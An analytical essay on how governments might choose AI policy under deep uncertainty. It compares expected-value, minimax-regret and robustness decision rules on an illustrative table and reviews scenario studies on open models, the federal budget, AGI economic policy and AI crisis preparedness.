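Governments that meet in 2027 will have to choose policies before anyone knows which forecast of AI is right. Jones and Bostrom calculate the best choice for a given level of risk. But analysts disagree enormously about how large the risk is, a problem researchers call deep uncertainty, so a government may want a way to choose that depends less on probabilities.

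### Three decision rules

Suppose a government can adopt light rules for AI, moderate rules such as compulsory testing, or strict limits on the computing power companies use for training. The table gives illustrative scores, from 0 to 100, for how well each policy would turn out in three possible futures.

| | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 70 | 100 | 0 |
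| Moderate rules | 65 | 80 | 30 |
| Strict limits | 50 | 40 | 60 |

To maximise expected value, the government multiplies each score by the probability of that future and adds up the results. If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, light rules are worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 75. Moderate rules are worth 67.5 and strict limits 47, so the government chooses light rules.

The government could instead minimise its worst regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. Light rules have a worst regret of 60, because strict limits would score 60 points more in the dangerous future. Strict limits also have a worst regret of 60, because they would score 40 if AI were fast and safe, while light rules would score 100. Moderate rules have a worst regret of only 30, so the government would choose them.

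Finally, it could look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in every future. If the lowest acceptable score is 40, only strict limits qualify. People who agree on every score in the table would therefore choose a different policy depending on which of the three rules they use.

Each decision rule has a weakness. With expected value, the best policy depends on the probabilities assigned to the three futures. If the dangerous future becomes more likely and the probabilities of the other two keep the same ratio, light rules are best while the chance of danger is below 28%, moderate rules between 28% and 47%, and strict limits above 47%. Real estimates of the danger from AI range from almost none to near certainty, so people who all maximise expected value could support any of the three policies.

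Minimising regret needs no probabilities, but adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose an official adds a complete shutdown of AI, which scores 10, 0 and 100. Moderate rules now fall 70 points short of the best policy in the dangerous future, while the worst regret for strict limits is still 60. Adding the shutdown would therefore make the government switch from moderate rules to strict limits.

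Which policies count as robust depends on where the minimum is set. If it were 30, moderate rules would qualify along with strict limits, and the government would need another reason to choose between them. If it were 45, no policy would qualify. The two rules that ignore probabilities also give a very unlikely future as much weight as a likely one, so their results depend heavily on who decides which futures to include.

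### Building a list of futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has tried to make that decision systematically. Its report *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios for policymakers. The researchers began with 25 factors that could shape AI's future, kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible, and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. These have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results with feedback from 20 experts. They deliberately assigned no probabilities to the scenarios.

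The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control its development:

- In The Plateau, progress slows and many developers have capable models. Governments mainly have to deal with misuse.
- In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. Governments have to protect workers and may find the companies too powerful to challenge.
- In Diplomacy, a major incident slows AI development. One ending keeps progress under control, while in the other competition starts up again.
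- In Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments back rival projects, which lead either to war or to a long standoff.
- In Take-off, AI systems improve themselves very quickly, which makes alignment the most urgent problem.

The Plateau has two endings, which depend on whether a leading company's last attempt at a breakthrough in 2027 succeeds. If it fails, investors lose interest, but cheap and useful AI spreads and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and researchers soon remove its safeguards. Hackers then attack small companies and local governments. Governments ban the publication of large models, but copies of this one are already widespread. A permissive policy on open models works well in the first ending and badly in the second, and a government would have to choose its policy before knowing which was coming.

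The choice of futures can also bias the results. The researchers left out futures in which people can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They did so because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures unlikely. A ban on open models would therefore look better in this test than in one that included the harmless futures. The scenarios are also becoming outdated, since their content is from April 2025. In The Plateau, AI progress has flattened by late 2026, but METR was measuring rapid growth in time horizons at that point.

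### Four futures for the federal budget

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how AI could affect American taxes and spending over 30 years. They start from the official projections of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and add four scenarios:

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
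|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth |
| Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | 2% | Workers and owners of capital in the richest fifth |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

Like the Centre for Future Generations, they assign no probabilities to their scenarios. For each scenario, they estimate what would happen to the budget if Congress did nothing, then consider how it might respond through general taxes and spending, support for people who lose their jobs, and the taxation and ownership of capital.

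Without extra growth from AI, the CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in three decades. With shared gains, GDP is about 16% higher by then and debt reaches only 136%. About 30 of the 39 percentage points of improvement come from government spending that grows more slowly than the economy, and extra tax revenue explains little. For example, pensions for people who have already retired rise with prices, so they would fall behind workers' pay.

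Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this. Apart from the largest benefit programmes, federal spending has stayed roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. If Congress let all spending keep pace with the economy, only about nine percentage points of the improvement would remain, and debt would still reach roughly 166% of GDP. So even the most benign scenario would not solve the debt problem by itself.

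Congress could easily make a policy that works in only one of these futures. If it cut taxes now because it expected AI to raise growth, and the growth never came, the debt would be even larger than the CBO projects. By contrast, spending on a programme that pays people when they lose their jobs adjusts automatically to the number of job losses. Dynan and colleagues conclude that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable.

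But testing a policy can show only that it is robust to the futures tested. In Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, unemployment rises by two percentage points within 30 years. In the extreme scenario from the Anthropic Institute's model, it rises by about eight points within four years. A programme that could handle all four budget scenarios might still collapse in that one. Dynan and colleagues also leave out a future in which AI has little economic effect, because it would raise few new problems for the budget. That future would still be a useful test, because an expensive new programme would be most wasteful there.

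### Rating economic policies

A policy that works in every future is of little use if no government can carry it out. Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at Google DeepMind, therefore consider how feasible a policy is as well as how well it would last across scenarios. Their paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluates eleven policies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It also considers how each policy would affect people's welfare and resilience, and whether it would give them agency and democratic power.

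These criteria can conflict. A payment that replaces lost wages could improve welfare a lot but leave people dependent on whoever runs the government. Shares that nobody could take away might give people more power but would be harder for a government to introduce. Rating policies on each criterion separately shows these tradeoffs, whereas a single average could hide that a policy was impossible to carry out.

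*Economic Policy for AGI*, a DeepMind research paper, compares 24 measures in futures that range from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy that governments would introduce in phases. The strategy centres on a negative income tax and includes targeted support for industry.

Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income is low, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. Suppose the government guarantees $20,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned, so people who earn $40,000 or more receive nothing. If AI cut a person's pay from $50,000 to $10,000, that person would start to receive $15,000 a year without any new law.

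This makes the policy's spending robust, because payments grow only if people need them. The funding is less robust, because payments would rise just as taxes on wages brought in less, so a government would eventually have to tax capital. The researchers rated the measures with an automated multi-agent method, which can compare many ideas quickly but provides no new evidence about how people would behave.

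### Preparing for an AI crisis

Benefits can change over months or years, but a government may have only days to respond to a crisis. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that officials usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. This works badly when nobody can predict the details. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a virus, as happened with Covid-19.

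Mengesha and colleagues start instead from what a government should be able to do. They consider four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they use three yes-or-no distinctions, such as whether the harm is intentional, to define eight kinds of scenario. They then list 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system already in use.

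Raters judge whether a capability applies in a scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. A decision rule then determines which ratings count as a success:

| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It can stop the crisis without severe side effects |
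| Do no harm | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | It helps and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | It helps and nothing can replace it in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities. Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries almost always at the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use counted in 32%, more than any other capability.

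If that pattern holds, governments could start to prepare before they agree on how much risk to accept. But the evidence is thin, because the team assigned the ratings itself, rated each capability at most twice, and calls the specific ranking tentative. And four of the five rules accept any capability that is at least moderately effective, so we should expect their rankings to be similar.

The choice of scenarios may have affected the result too. When American emergency planners drew up 15 national scenarios, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed their list of capabilities towards it. Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid a similar skew by covering every combination of their three distinctions, but when several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe ones. They acknowledge that their scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress.

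### Measures that several camps support

People who disagree about the future of AI still support some of the same measures:

- **Better measurement.** Anthropic wants better economic statistics and wants AI companies to report how customers use their products. Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems and research on the harms that AI causes in use.
- **Incident reporting.** The Paris Call and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact both cover it, and the AI Futures Project would go much further by publishing most AI research.
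- **Government expertise.** Most respondents in the European Delphi survey considered well-funded, well-staffed regulators important. MIRI wants governments to have inspectors ready for a halt, and the Trump administration wants to test powerful models with their developers, which also takes technical staff.
- **Screening of DNA orders.** The Trump administration and Narayanan and Kapoor both support it.
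- **Retraining.** It was the most popular policy with every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed, and the Trump administration's Action Plan includes money for it.

Some economists see such measures as a reason not to wait for better forecasts. Anthropic sorted its 2025 collection of policy ideas by scenario and included a group of policies for nearly all scenarios, even those with modest effects on jobs. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now.

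*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) turns this approach into a general strategy. It argues that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate much more powerful AI later. Bullock (2026) presents the strategy as an alternative both to self-regulation and to heavy restrictions on models that developers haven't proved safe. Measures that could help include transparency, reporting, evaluations, cybersecurity standards and more technical hiring, according to the show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 456* that Winter and Bullock think governments should spend extraordinary sums on such preparation, because even a large cost would be small compared with what is at stake.

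The camps want these measures for different reasons, so their agreement could be fragile. Narayanan and Kapoor hope better information will help ordinary institutions adapt, while MIRI wants inspectors so that governments can shut down AI development. An accelerationist who accepts government experts as advisers might oppose hiring the same people if they were likely to enforce a halt.

### Whether these measures are enough

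A measure that helps a little in many futures can win wide support and still fail in the worst one. In the crisis-preparedness pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. A government with only the six most popular capabilities would still be unable to manage the crisis. The capabilities that only existential scenarios required all involved containing computing power, models, systems in use or infrastructure. A government that looked only for broadly useful measures could easily leave these out.

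Economic preparation has a similar weakness. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 crisis games with people from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers, and concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The games started from a severe crisis, so they can't show how likely one is, but they suggest that retraining and better statistics would not be enough if one came.

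In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that safety advocates, including his company, had mostly campaigned for transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs because these measures preserved options. He added that they "are not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible.

Keeping options open can be very valuable if governments use them in time. In the invented example, suppose the government starts with light rules and switches to strict limits if it discovers that AI is dangerous. If it always discovers this early enough, it scores 70, 100 and 60, the best available result in each future. If it switches too late, it scores 0 in the dangerous future. To average at least 40 there, it would have to recognise the danger and act early enough in at least two-thirds of cases.

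Measurement and incident reports make a government more likely to notice danger, but they don't give it the power to act. The camps agree mostly on measures of this kind. They disagree much more about the laws and equipment a government would need to stop a company, so the measures they agree on could leave officials aware of a danger but unable to act on it.

Waiting for clearer evidence can make this worse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality*, a post about the essay, explicitly assumes that building the necessary institutions will take years. Winter and Bullock warn that governments that wait until the evidence is beyond doubt will probably start too late for a measured response. Some decisions also can't be undone. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, as governments find in the darker ending of The Plateau.

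Acting early can close off options too. Cures delayed by a ban can't help people who have already died, and officials may refuse to give up powers they no longer need. These risks are a good reason to build regulatory capacity before imposing strict limits, but waiting also benefits AI companies, which would face few restrictions in the meantime. Anyone who proposes to regulate later should therefore be able to point to the staff, budget and legal authority that governments are acquiring now.

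One way to avoid both mistakes is to agree in advance on what would trigger stronger action. Some AI companies already make "if-then commitments", which require specified safeguards once a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Governments could also disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the dispute could last until it was too late to act.

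A legislature could reduce that danger by deciding beforehand who makes the judgement. For example, it could let a regulator suspend a training run for 60 days on strong but incomplete evidence, and require a vote to extend the suspension. The regulator could then act before everyone agreed, and a mistaken suspension would expire on its own. Sixty days might be enough to investigate one model, but the legislature would still have to choose how to handle a danger that took years to resolve.
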